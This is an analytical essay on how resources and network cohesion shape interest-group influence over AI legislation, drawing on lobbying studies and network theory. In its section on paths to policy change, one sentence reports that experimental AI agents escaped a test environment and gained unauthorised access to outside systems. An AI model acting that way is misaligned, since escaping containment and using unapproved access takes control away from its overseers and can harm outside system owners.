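# Resources and network cohesion as sources of influence in AI governance

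## The question, the coalitions and what counts as influence

Interest groups are organisations, such as companies, trade associations, unions, charities and campaign groups, that try to shape public policy without holding office. Political scientists have long argued about why some of them get their way and others do not. One school attributes success to resources, meaning money, staff, expertise, members, public support and allies who hold office. Another attributes it to how closely groups work with one another and with policymakers.

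AI governance covers the laws, standards and voluntary commitments that apply to companies building AI systems. Technology firms, investors and safety advocates have fought over the same bills for several years, so the field offers a chance to test whether a coalition wins because it has more resources or because its members are better connected to one another.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Interest Group Influence in Retirement Policy* (Scott, 2010) makes the case for relationships. It studies US pension lobbying, where 392 Washington organisations filed lobbying reports at least once between 1998 and 2004. Scott did not deny that budgets and staff matter, but argued that ties are also a resource because they make influence easier to find and use. This is reasonable as theory, but it can't be used to test resources against ties, because any win through connections would also count as a win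 through resources. The comparison only works if the two are defined separately, with resources as what a coalition can draw on and network cohesion as how closely its members are tied to one another.

### Subsystems and coalitions

"Coalition" has a fairly exact meaning in this literature, taken from the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. They started from the policy subsystem, the set of people and organisations that regularly try to shape policy on one subject in one jurisdiction, such as water policy in California. Its members include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and some judges.

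Subsystems overlap, and small ones sit inside larger ones. Californian AI policy is part of US AI policy and shares people with energy policy and child protection. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (2007), writing with Christopher Weible, advised researchers to decide where a subsystem ends by following the institutions that structure how participants deal with each other. Car pollution counted as a subsystem separate from air pollution in general because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own large unit in the federal environment agency and its own lobbyists. The same chapter separates mature subsystems, where agencies and interest groups have long had specialist units, from nascent ones. AI regulation looks nascent by that standard, which is a reason for caution about any pattern in it.

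An advocacy coalition is a group of actors in a subsystem who share core policy beliefs and coordinate their efforts over time. In *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*, Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020) list five attributes: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability. Coordination can be weak, as when groups watch what their allies do and adjust, or strong, as when they write a joint plan and carry it out. The framework's founders expected allies and opponents on a major controversy to stay the same for roughly a decade, but Weible and Nohrstedt report in *The advocacy coalition framework* that earlier studies found both steady membership and defections.

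The shared beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, liberty and equality, or government and markets; people mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply such convictions to a whole subsystem. One example in AI is the belief that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe and that governments should therefore impose binding rules on their developers. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how quickly a developer must report an accident. Opponents can often agree on these. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who wanted to build and people who wanted to preserve the land could both accept limits on building on steep, eroding slopes.

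Conflict pushes allies together. People in a policy fight tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more wicked than they are, a tendency Sabatier and colleagues named the "devil shift". The fear makes them seek allies and hold on to them. A coalition may therefore be tight because its members feel threatened, so a researcher who finds close ties on the winning side still has to ask what produced them.

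How does policy change, then? Weible and Nohrstedt set out four paths:

- an event outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government;
- an event inside it, such as an accident in the regulated industry;
- learning, when experience or evidence slowly alters what coalition members believe;
- a negotiated agreement between rival coalitions.

Under their revised hypothesis, a major change needs at least one of these, and a coalition must also exploit the opening. An outside event matters mainly because it can redistribute resources, or open or close the places where decisions are made, so that a minority coalition can displace a dominant one. A related hypothesis is that the core of a programme survives as long as the coalition that created it stays in power, unless a higher level of government imposes a change, as the federal government would by preempting state AI laws.

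Events in 2026 illustrate the first two paths. An inside event came in July, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems, as The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* recounts. Later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a post that went viral. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that the importance voters attached to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The November midterm elections fit the outside path better. In a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration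 enforcement.

The other two paths look less promising for AI. Rival coalitions learn from each other most readily when they accept the same data and theory, which they don't on catastrophic risk. They negotiate when both find the status quo intolerable and neither can take its case elsewhere. But state legislatures, Congress, the White House and the EU all make AI policy, so a coalition that loses in one place can usually try another.

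### Access, preference attainment and influence

People use "influence" loosely for three things. Access is getting past a gatekeeper into a place where decisions happen, such as a meeting, a hearing or a newspaper. Preference attainment is how close the final policy is to what a group asked for, whether or not the group caused it. Influence itself is the difference the group made, compared with what would have happened without it.

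An episode in autumn 2026 shows the gap between having access and changing laws. Nate Soares, a safety advocate who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, had planned to meet one representative in Washington, but about six members of Congress came through the room, as thezvi relays from the magazine *Intelligencer*. That was a large gain in access, but it does not show whether any of them then voted differently. Scott's study has the same limit, because two of its three measures of "influence" are how often an organisation testifies to Congress and how often the press mentions it. Both are forms of access, so a finding that well-connected groups testify more would not establish that they change laws.

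A little arithmetic helps with the other two. Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10. Let *p* be the point a group wants, *o* the actual outcome and *c* the outcome had the group stayed at home. Then

influence = |*p* − *c*| − |*p* − *o*|.

Suppose a safety group wants 9 and the law ends up at 4, but would have ended up at 1 without the group's campaign. The campaign cut the distance between the law and the group's goal from 8 to 5, so the group's influence is 3, even though the law is still far from what it wanted. An industry group wants 1, and the law would have reached 7 without its lobbying. Its distance fell from 6 to 3, so its influence is also 3. A third group wanted 4 and did nothing, so it has perfect preference attainment but no influence.

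Nobody observes *c*, and *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives three reasons why it is hard to estimate. First, groups work through several channels. They lobby officials, campaign for public opinion, help choose who holds office, and sometimes get their way simply because governments fear that firms will invest elsewhere. Second, opponents lobby back, so a group that prevented something worse can look as if it lost. Third, influence may come before a bill exists, so a study that starts from published proposals will miss every proposal that lobbyists stopped before publication.

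Researchers have three usual ways round the problem.

In *reputation surveys*, researchers ask groups or outside experts who is influential. These surveys are cheap and can cover every channel of influence at once, but they measure perceptions. Dür notes that on European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. The devil shift would produce this pattern. Similarly, The Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to the AI safety movement, credits the movement with "inordinate influence", a description Soares would hardly have agreed with a year earlier.

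*Preference attainment studies* compare what groups wanted with what they got. One study of 26 EU issues coded whether each outcome reflected the preferences of the groups active on it. The method works even when all the lobbying is secret, and it can cover many cases. Its main fault is that researchers cannot easily distinguish influence from luck, or from the effect of a public that already agreed. Some scholars approximate *c* with the government's opening position, but that position may already allow for what a powerful lobby would accept. Results also depend on the choice of baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) found that assessments of success depend on whether they account for the reversion point, the situation that remains if no decision passes. *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2016) criticised the field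 for settling on this method without properly discussing what it can and cannot show.

*Process-tracing* follows one decision step by step, from a group's demands through its meetings to the final text. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that a club of European industrialists helped to bring about the Single European Act. Her evidence was the industrialists' access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of their ideas in the decisions, and the timing. The method's main weakness is missing evidence. If a meeting left no record, a strict researcher may wrongly conclude that the group had no influence. The work is also slow, so it covers few cases, usually the most contentious ones.

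Dür judges that process-tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, so a finding deserves most trust when both methods give the same result. That standard is hard to meet for AI laws because it is usually easy to find out what a group asked for and what the statute contains, but much harder to find out who changed a clause.

### The AI coalitions

McQue (2026) stresses in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the AI debate has more than two sides. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts six factions in the United States alone. Three coalitions matter most for comparing resources with cohesion.

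The safety coalition consists of organisations, funders and officials who want binding rules against severe risks from advanced AI. Its policy core is the belief that such systems could be catastrophic and that voluntary promises are not enough. Members include research and advocacy bodies such as the Center for AI Safety and, less comfortably, the AI developer Anthropic, which has funded the pro-regulation Public First network. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report drawing on Politico, describes the electoral side of this alliance as a mix of technology-policy veterans, consumer and antitrust groups, and engineers who became rich from the technology they fear. Members disagree about strategy, with some wanting developers to stop advancing AI capabilities and others wanting the most responsible developers to stay in front.

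The industry coalition consists of AI developers, other technology firms, investors and trade associations. Many prefer a single federal law to a set of state laws and argue that regulation entrenches large incumbents and helps China. They do not always lobby on the same side. Ynet puts OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite camps in the 2026 campaign, yet Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race With a Dose of MAGA Optimism* (2026), a column published five weeks before the vote, attacks both companies for wanting government guardrails and a slowdown. The coalition literature would lead one to expect such movement, since groups with a material stake have more room to change position than groups with a cause.

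The accelerationists' cause is faster AI development, and they oppose most rules on it on principle. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical account, lists the main tenets of the Silicon Valley version, "effective accelerationism": everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, and intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. A Townhall column calls President Trump "the tech accelerationist" and praises the White House for choosing self-policing and voluntary audits. The columnist criticises OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that a slowdown would freeze competition and protect a duopoly. Accelerationists and large AI companies are therefore allies against many bills but not a single coalition.

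Other groups join these coalitions case by case. Scholars of AI ethics, whom *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls critical AI scholars, reject talk of speculative catastrophe and point to present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. Civil rights organisations share many of those concerns. Child-safety campaigners care about how chatbots affect minors. Unions worry about jobs and about who controls the technology, and in 2026 two teachers' unions helped fund a group that campaigned against candidates friendly to the AI industry. Residents who fight data centres mostly object to noise, environmental damage and electricity bills. All of these groups may back a bill that safety advocates also want, but they seldom share the safety coalition's policy core, so in the framework's terms they are partners on a proposal, not members of the coalition.

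### What each account predicts

Take a rich, loose coalition and a poorer, tight one, and let them fight over a bill.

If resources decide the outcome, the side with more resources should win, and more reliably as the gap widens. How well its members get on should make little difference. But public support and friendly officials both count as resources, so after almost any result a researcher can find some resource that the winner had more of. The claim can be tested only if the researcher measures the resources before the vote.

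If cohesion decides the outcome, the poorer side should win more often than its budget would suggest. Its members already trust each other, so they share information easily and can agree on one request. Ties to decision-makers help in a similar way. Scott gives the example of a congressional aide who needs a hearing witness and, through earlier contact, already knows whom to call and whether that person will say what the committee needs. But Scott also saw a drawback to close ties. When four organisations work closely together, an aide has no particular reason to pick one over the others, and each has less freedom to say anything distinctive. An organisation that links otherwise unconnected groups may do better than one inside a close-knit circle.

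Perhaps neither matters as much as breadth, the number of different kinds of interest that a coalition unites. Sabatier and Weible argued that the more consensus a political system requires for major change, the more reason coalitions have to be inclusive. In the United States a bill can be blocked at many points, so a law usually needs more than a bare majority. A bill that parents, unions and engineers all support may pass where one from a small group of researchers would not, however disciplined the group. Scott expected breadth to help single organisations too, and measured it by how much their agendas overlap with those of other groups. The overlap between two groups is the number of issues they share divided by the square root of the product of their issue counts. Two groups working on four and nine issues, with three in common, score 3 ÷ √36 = 0.5. A group with a high average score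 looks representative of the whole field, which should make it attractive to an aide or a reporter.

Each new kind of member brings new disagreements to a coalition. Commercial and recreational fishers in California united against marine protected areas but disagreed about what was harming the fish, and their coordination split along that line. AI coalitions could split in the same way. The Center for AI Safety concedes that opposition to data centres is weak evidence of how much voters worry about AI itself, and that blocking construction may do little to reduce catastrophic risk. If breadth is what makes coalitions succeed, broad coalitions should win the measures that all their partners want and lose those that only the safety core cares about.

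The three explanations are hard to separate, since money pays for the staff who maintain relationships, and a coalition that looks likely to win attracts both donors and partners. The evidence is clearest when the richer side loses, or when the same coalition, with much the same budget, wins in one legislature and fails in the next. Which side is richer also needs checking in each case. In the 2026 midterms, by Ynet's figures, groups on the safety side, which favour regulation, outspent the industry's.

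## How money, staff and access become influence

Outspending an opponent helps only if the money pays for something lawmakers respond to. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), by the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, put resources at the centre of research on campaigning. Earlier scholars had mostly explained protest movements by how aggrieved people felt. McCarthy and Zald argued that grievances are common at almost any time, so they can't explain why one movement grows and another never starts. They attributed the difference to how much money and labour organisers can gather. Much of it may come from "conscience constituents", people who support a cause without expecting to gain from it themselves.

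Sabatier and Weible list six coalition resources: legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters willing to turn out, money and skilful leadership. Some of these are much easier to acquire than others. A rich coalition can commission research or hire organisers within weeks, but it can't simply buy a committee chair's authority, and an unpopular cause may stay unpopular after an expensive advertising campaign.

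The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with much at stake have an advantage in gathering resources. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save 50 million people $4 each. The public's gain is twice the companies' loss. But if a $3 million campaign could defeat the rule, any one of the companies would profit from paying for it alone. A citizen would save only $4, whether or not she contributed to a campaign for the rule, so she has little reason to help. Protection from an AI catastrophe would also benefit nearly everyone, so on Olson's argument people will underfund campaigns for it unless conscience constituents contribute.

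### Four routes from resources to policy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) gives several reasons to doubt the popular suspicion that donors buy votes. No court will enforce a trade of money for votes, so either party can back out. The sums are also small, with the typical contribution from a political action committee (PAC), which collects money for candidates, well under $1,000. One careful study of farm bills implied that farm groups had won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990, an implausibly low price for a vote. PACs also give most to legislators who already agree with them.

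Donations may instead buy time with officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a field experiment with 191 congressional offices. A political organisation asked each office to meet local people who had all donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew about the donations. Because the offices were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that being a donor makes it easier to meet officials. The experiment did not track whether these meetings affected legislation.

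In Hall and Deardorff's own theory, a legislator has to work on a policy to influence it, by drafting amendments, negotiating and persuading colleagues, but her office doesn't have time to do this for every issue she cares about. Lobbyists who share her goal offer free research, political intelligence and staff work. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy and compare it to a matching grant.

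Suppose an office has 40 staff hours a week to divide between an AI bill and a farm bill, and an interest group matches each hour the office spends on the AI bill with an hour of its own. If the office gives each bill 20 hours, the AI bill gets 40 hours of work and moves faster, though the legislator hasn't changed her mind. She could also cut her office's work on the AI bill to ten hours, still get 20 hours of work on it, and spend the time saved on the farm bill. The group therefore wants an ally who cares a lot about its issue, because one who merely agrees might shift her staff's time to other bills.

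This explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with people already on their side, and why congressional offices welcome think tanks that have no PAC and few members. In an example from the interviews in *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), one organisation sorted the House of Representatives into 223 opponents, 131 supporters and 81 members with mixed records. It passed the lists to allied whips, the members who count and round up votes, and the allies then did much of the persuading themselves. A subsidy needs a friendly legislator to receive it, so a coalition with no allies in office can't use this route, however rich it is.

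Lobbyists can also use information to persuade legislators. They often know more than legislators about what a policy would do or how voters would react, and an undecided legislator may change position after hearing it. Legislators know that lobbyists have a reason to mislead them, so lobbyists benefit from a reputation for honesty. Hall and Deardorff accept that persuasion happens but think it is fairly uncommon. If it were the main purpose of lobbying, lobbyists would concentrate on undecided legislators, which they don't do. Legislators can also consult colleagues, committee reports and their own polls, which usually tell them enough to decide whether to vote yes or no. This second objection is weaker for a new technical subject such as AI, where fewer officials can check what a lobbyist tells them.

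The remaining route to influence is governments' fear that firms will invest elsewhere. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom traced this fear to governments' dependence on private companies for jobs and growth. A company may benefit from it without lobbying or making a threat. How much the fear matters depends on what the company could move. A developer can build its next data centre in another state, but it can't escape a law that covers every product sold in a large market unless it gives up the customers there. Studies that measure resources by lobbying budgets will miss this kind of power.

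### The study of 98 issues

Researchers had long disagreed about whether resources help lobbyists win, partly because they tended to study famous votes. Leech and colleagues, and the same team in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), wanted a sample of all the issues lobbyists work on. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to payment rules for clinical social workers.

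The team followed 98 issues for about four years from 1999, using more than 300 interviews and a large collection of documents. They identified 2,221 major participants, about 40% of them government officials, and sorted them into 214 "sides". A side is everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they work together, so it is looser than an advocacy coalition. The researchers then scored whether each side got all, part or none of what it wanted, which measures preference attainment rather than influence.

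The average company in the sample reported about $1 million in lobbying expenses, compared with $177,000 for the average citizen group, and had more than twice as many allies at the highest level of government. Leech and colleagues still found citizen groups more prominent than Olson might have expected. These groups made up about 14% of registered lobbying organisations but 26% of the interest groups that played a major part in the 98 disputes.

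Money barely predicted who won. The correlations between a single organisation's resources and its success lay between −0.09 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adding up the resources of everyone on a side made little difference. Of the resources, only the number of mid-level government allies, such as committee leaders and senior department officials, had a statistically significant link to a side's success. The highest correlation for these allies was 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in outcomes.

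The team also compared the sides within each issue. Depending on the resource, the side with more of it won between 45% and 56% of the time, and none of these figures differed significantly from 50%. Leech and colleagues argued that if money bought influence, the split should be 80/20 or at least 60/40. The data rule out 80/20. But each comparison covered at most 64 issues, which gives a result of 52% a margin of error of about 12 points, so the study could have missed a real 60/40 advantage.

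These widely quoted figures come from the 2007 paper and reappear in a July 2008 manuscript of the book. Some of them differ considerably in the November 2008 lecture slides titled *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008).

| Resource | Side with more of it won, 2007 | Side with more of it won, November 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level government allies | 45% of 31 issues | 78% of 23 issues |
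| Recent former officials as lobbyists | 55% of 40 | 63% of 35 |
| Mid-level government allies | 56% of 55 | 60% of 48 |
| Companies' finances | 48% of 37 | 53% of 34 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% of 64 | 52% of 58 |
| Associations' finances | 55% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Members | 53% of 64 | 50% of 58 |

The later version leaves out ties, but that alone can't explain the difference. For high-level allies, the number of wins rose from 14 (45% of 31 issues) to 18 (78% of 23), so something else in the coding must have changed too. According to Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) in *Partners in Advocacy*, the published book kept the 78%. The finding about money held after the revision, but the finding that high-level allies in government make no difference did not.

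The size of the gap between the sides' resources also matters. Baumgartner and colleagues subtracted the opponents' resources from each side's own and controlled for other factors, such as the position of the president's administration. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the chance of success over two years from 76% to 94% for defenders of existing policy and from 17% to 32% for challengers. After four years, the effect had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

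The administration had a larger effect. When it wanted change, the defenders' chance of success fell from 88% to 29%. When it opposed change, the challengers' chance fell from 24% to 6%. Overall, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, according to the book's synopsis.

### Why the richer side did not win more often

Existing policy was very hard to change. After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant and 13 modest. Defenders of existing policy often need only raise doubts, while challengers have to get busy people to pay attention, find a legislator to champion the proposal and get it through two chambers.

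Even a coalition with major advantages can fail. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign against a 3% federal tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, nearly 100 supporting groups, public sympathy and no organised opposition, and the House passed their bill with only two votes against. The bill failed after the Senate ran out of time and the budget surplus disappeared.

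This advantage for the status quo also changes what a test of money can find. Baumgartner sets out the reasoning in simple equations. Suppose that policy reflects the power of the groups involved, plus some luck:

policy = power + luck.

Then over any period

change in policy = change in power + luck.

If nobody's power changes much in four years, any policy changes in that time will look random, even though power produced the existing policy. Banks may have already won so much that the next change could as easily go against them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the same data, because money could have helped groups win earlier even if there is no link between money and winning in the data.

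The argument also applies differently to AI, because there have been few earlier rounds of AI legislation in which the powerful could have written their preferences into law, and the coalitions' resources have changed quickly. Under Baumgartner's equations, resources should therefore predict policy change better for AI than they did on the 98 issues. Where no AI law exists, however, the status quo still favours opponents of regulation, who win if nothing happens.

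Counter-mobilisation occurs when a group's campaign brings in opponents or makes existing ones work harder, so a large budget on one side tends to produce a large one on the other. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy did not change and 0.40 on issues where it did. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Mahoney and Baumgartner report that opponents of a patients' bill of rights spent $41 million on lobbying and supporters spent $20 million. Super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections, may have drawn each other into the 2026 AI campaign in the same way.

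Matching budgets don't prove that one side was reacting to the other, because a high-stakes dispute would attract money to both sides anyway. The lopsided cases only partly support Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusion that the wealthier side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. Defenders with a large lead in resources won six times out of seven, but challengers with a large lead got some change on only five issues out of twelve, or 42%, about the same as the rate for all 98 issues.

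Rich and poor groups also lobby together. The telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to make their campaign more sympathetic, and drug companies joined AIDS activists to seek more funding for medicines. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so a poor group can win because of a rich ally's money, and a rich group can lose alongside poor allies.

An example shows how this can hide an effect of wealth. Suppose the side with more money always wins. Side A has three groups with budgets of $10 million, $1 million and $1 million. Side B's have $5 million, $4 million and $2 million. Side A wins with $12 million against $11 million. But two of the three richest groups lost, and two of the three poorest won. Across the six groups, the correlation between budget and winning is only 0.05, although money decided the result.

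The example also shows a limit of this explanation, since comparing the two sides' total resources would show that the richer side had won. Mixed alliances can therefore account for the weak correlations among individual organisations, but not for the near-even results when Leech and colleagues compared whole sides. They do, however, narrow the gap in resources between sides. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the pharmaceutical industry's trade association faced ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. The industry's lead was much smaller once Baumgartner and colleagues counted everyone's allies. The industry still lost, because President Clinton allowed the generics by executive order.

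A group's allies may also affect how it fares against business. Business beat unions on nine of the eleven issues where they opposed each other. It won nine and lost seven against alliances of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. This suggests that broader alliances help, though 27 issues are too few to settle the question.

### Do other studies contradict these findings?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 proposed policy changes from opinion surveys and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of average and affluent citizens and the positions of about 40 powerful interest groups and industries. When they accounted for all three, the preferences of affluent citizens and the balance of interest group positions each predicted policy, while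 the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* offers a way to reconcile the two studies. It argues that Washington is so crowded that only organisations able to lobby everywhere at once can stand out. The 100 businesses and business associations that spend the most on lobbying account for 37% to 48% of all business lobbying spending, and by 2012 about nine in ten of them had been in the top 100 the year before. On this view, Gilens and Page studied the top tier, which usually gets its way, while Baumgartner and colleagues studied everyone.

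But Baumgartner and colleagues also looked at the most powerful lobbies. They counted how many members of *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" ranking were on each side of an issue and found no relationship with success. Gilens and Page drew most of their groups from the same rankings, so the choice of groups can't explain the disagreement between the two studies.

A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Gilens and Page used the balance between powerful groups for and against a proposal. Baumgartner and colleagues counted the Power 25 members on one side without subtracting those on the other, even though members opposed each other on 17 issues. When they did subtract opponents' resources, they also found an effect, at least for the first two years. Gilens and Page's full model explains only about 7% of the variation in policy, so it does not show that powerful interests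 decide most outcomes. With 1,779 cases, their study could detect even a weak relationship. They also recorded groups' positions rather than their spending, so their results do not directly test the influence of money.

Kalla and Broockman's experiment is easier to reconcile with the other evidence. Donors can get more meetings without getting better laws if their opponents also have meetings or if the legislator already agreed with them. Access could also affect which issues an office works on, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

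The original team, in Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues' *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, has since returned to its 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. The abstract gives no results. A longer view would be useful because four years is too short to see whether small advantages add up.

Mahoney and Baumgartner used the same data to ask why officials become leading advocates for one side. They found that officials respond to the overall line-up of forces on an issue rather than to any single lobby's resources. Money might therefore work indirectly, with a well-resourced side attracting powerful officials whose support helps it win. This is hard to confirm because the researchers did not record when each participant joined, although their interviews suggested that lobbyists usually came first. They also argue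 that officials prefer to spend their time on causes likely to succeed. If so, some of the 78% success rate of sides with more high-level allies comes from officials choosing likely winners rather than from their help.

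## How ties between organisations become influence

Two groups may have equal budgets and deal with equally friendly officials but differ in whom they can call for help. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2010), in *Centrality in Politics*, argue that an actor's position in a network is a source of power in its own right. In their example, the friendships and favours a senator builds by working with colleagues matter more than her wealth for sponsoring bills and amendments.

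Rich actors do not always hold the best positions in a network. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery think wealth sometimes secures those positions, as a supporter of the resource view could argue, but they treat this as something to test. A large economy may help to put a state at the centre of other networks, while a state that builds nuclear weapons may gain military strength but lose diplomatic ties. Hafner-Burton, Kahler and Montgomery (2009), in *Network Analysis for International Relations*, point out that the United States is only a middling power in the network of preferential trade agreements, where European states rank higher.

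### Access, brokerage and the option to leave

Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe three forms of network power and illustrate them with an invented network of five states. Two states have a tie if they belong to the same international organisation, and the tie is stronger the more memberships they share.

Access is power that comes from having many strong ties. It includes reaching other members of the network, so it is broader than the access to officials that lobbyists seek. France has the most access in the example, sharing four memberships with the United States and two with China. Each tie can bring information or support, but it also brings obligations. An alliance can pull a state into a war it would rather avoid. Similarly, a campaign group that has signed joint letters with ten allies can't easily accept a compromise they dislike.

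Brokerage is the influence an actor gains by linking groups that are otherwise unconnected. China has fewer shared memberships than France, but it is the only link between Iran and North Korea on one side and France and the United States on the other. China can therefore pass on, withhold or distort messages between the two sides.

The remaining form of power is the ability to leave. Iran and North Korea have identical ties in the invented network, but in reality Iran depends less on China than North Korea does, so China would have to take an Iranian threat to leave more seriously. A lobbying coalition that needs the public support of a respected medical association may have to accept the association's terms if the association could campaign alone. This form of power is hard to separate from resources, because an organisation with its own lobbyists and donors can leave more easily.

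### Measuring density and betweenness

Researchers usually measure cohesion by density, the number of ties that exist in a network divided by the number that could exist. Each of *n* organisations could have a tie to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every tie twice, so the number of possible ties is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If *L* ties exist, then

density = 2*L* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Betweenness measures brokerage by how often an organisation lies on the shortest chain of ties between two others. Each pair of other organisations adds 1 to the organisation's total if the shortest chain between them runs through it, or a fraction if only some of several equally short chains do. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives a score between 0 and 1.

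Suppose six organisations support the same AI bill. A, B and C work on catastrophic risk, while D, E and F work on child safety. If every pair cooperates, the network has 15 ties and a density of 2 × 15 / (6 × 5) = 1. Each organisation can reach the others directly, so each has a betweenness of 0.

Now suppose that all members of each trio cooperate with one another, but the only tie between the trios is between C and D. The network has 7 of 15 possible ties, a density of 0.47. The five organisations other than C form ten pairs, and six of those pairs (A or B with D, E or F) can communicate only through C. C's betweenness is therefore 6/10 = 0.6. D's is the same, and the other four organisations score 0.

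If C leaves, A and B lose contact with the child-safety groups, and only four of the ten remaining pairs of organisations can still reach each other. D's betweenness falls to 0, although D has done nothing, because no other organisations now connect through it. If A leaves instead, the other five stay in contact. Density alone would not reveal this difference, since it falls only to 0.40 when C leaves and rises to 0.50 when A does.

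If B and E also start to work together, no single departure can split the coalition. Density rises only to 0.53, but C's betweenness drops to 0.2. C might not welcome the new tie, because it makes C less important to the coalition.

| Network of six organisations | Ties | Density | Highest betweenness | Pairs still in contact if an organisation with the highest betweenness leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
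| All tied to each other | 15 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Two triangles, one link | 7 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Two triangles, two links | 8 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 10 of 10 |
| One hub with five partners | 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |

The last row shows a coalition in which one organisation coordinates five others that don't deal with each other. This leaves five relationships to maintain, instead of the 15 there would be if all six organisations dealt with each other, but the coalition collapses if the coordinating organisation leaves. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness that most networks face.

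### Closed networks and the gaps between groups

Social scientists disagree about which of these structures helps its members most. The sociologist James Coleman made the classic case for closed networks, which are usually dense and connect members so well that everyone's behaviour is noticed by the rest. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he used "social capital" for the advantages people draw from their relationships. He named three kinds: obligations and expectations, channels of information, and social norms. He argued that closure helps create the obligations and the norms.

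*The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) quotes at length one of Coleman's examples, the rotating-credit association. Its members pay into a shared fund at each meeting and take turns receiving the payout. Anyone whose turn comes early could disappear with the money, so the association can exist only where members trust each other. Wholesale diamond traders solve a similar problem by belonging to a community where a cheat would lose his reputation with everybody.

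Lobbying coalitions need trust for much the same reason. Olson's problem recurs inside them, since each member would like the others to pay for the campaign. A member may also be tempted to make a private deal. Suppose a legislator offers one organisation an amendment worth 3 to it if it drops the coalition's main demand, and the future cooperation of each ally is worth 1. In the fully connected coalition of six, all five allies would find out and stop cooperating, so the organisation would lose more than it gained. If only one ally would find out, the organisation would lose only 1, and if self-interested it would accept the deal. A closed coalition should therefore find it easier to punish free riders and keep its members to one message.

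Closure can also turn members of a coalition against one another. When everyone talks to everyone, a damaging rumour can spread as fast as a useful warning. Burt reports from his other research that closed networks are associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust.

Burt's theory emphasises the gaps between groups, which he calls structural holes. People on either side of a gap usually know about each other but are too busy with their own affairs to follow what the other group does. Information therefore circulates inside one group before it reaches the next, so anyone with contacts in both hears more of it, and sooner.

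He illustrates this with two people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's ties are all within one group, so his contacts tend to tell him the same things. Robert has ties to that group and to two others. Although they have the same number of contacts, almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through Robert, compared with about 5% for James.

Robert also partly controls what passes between the groups. He can decide when to bring two contacts together and on what terms, and he can present himself differently to each. An organisation that works with both AI researchers and trade unions might learn early that the unions will oppose a clause, draft a version acceptable to both, and have more say over the final text than either group.

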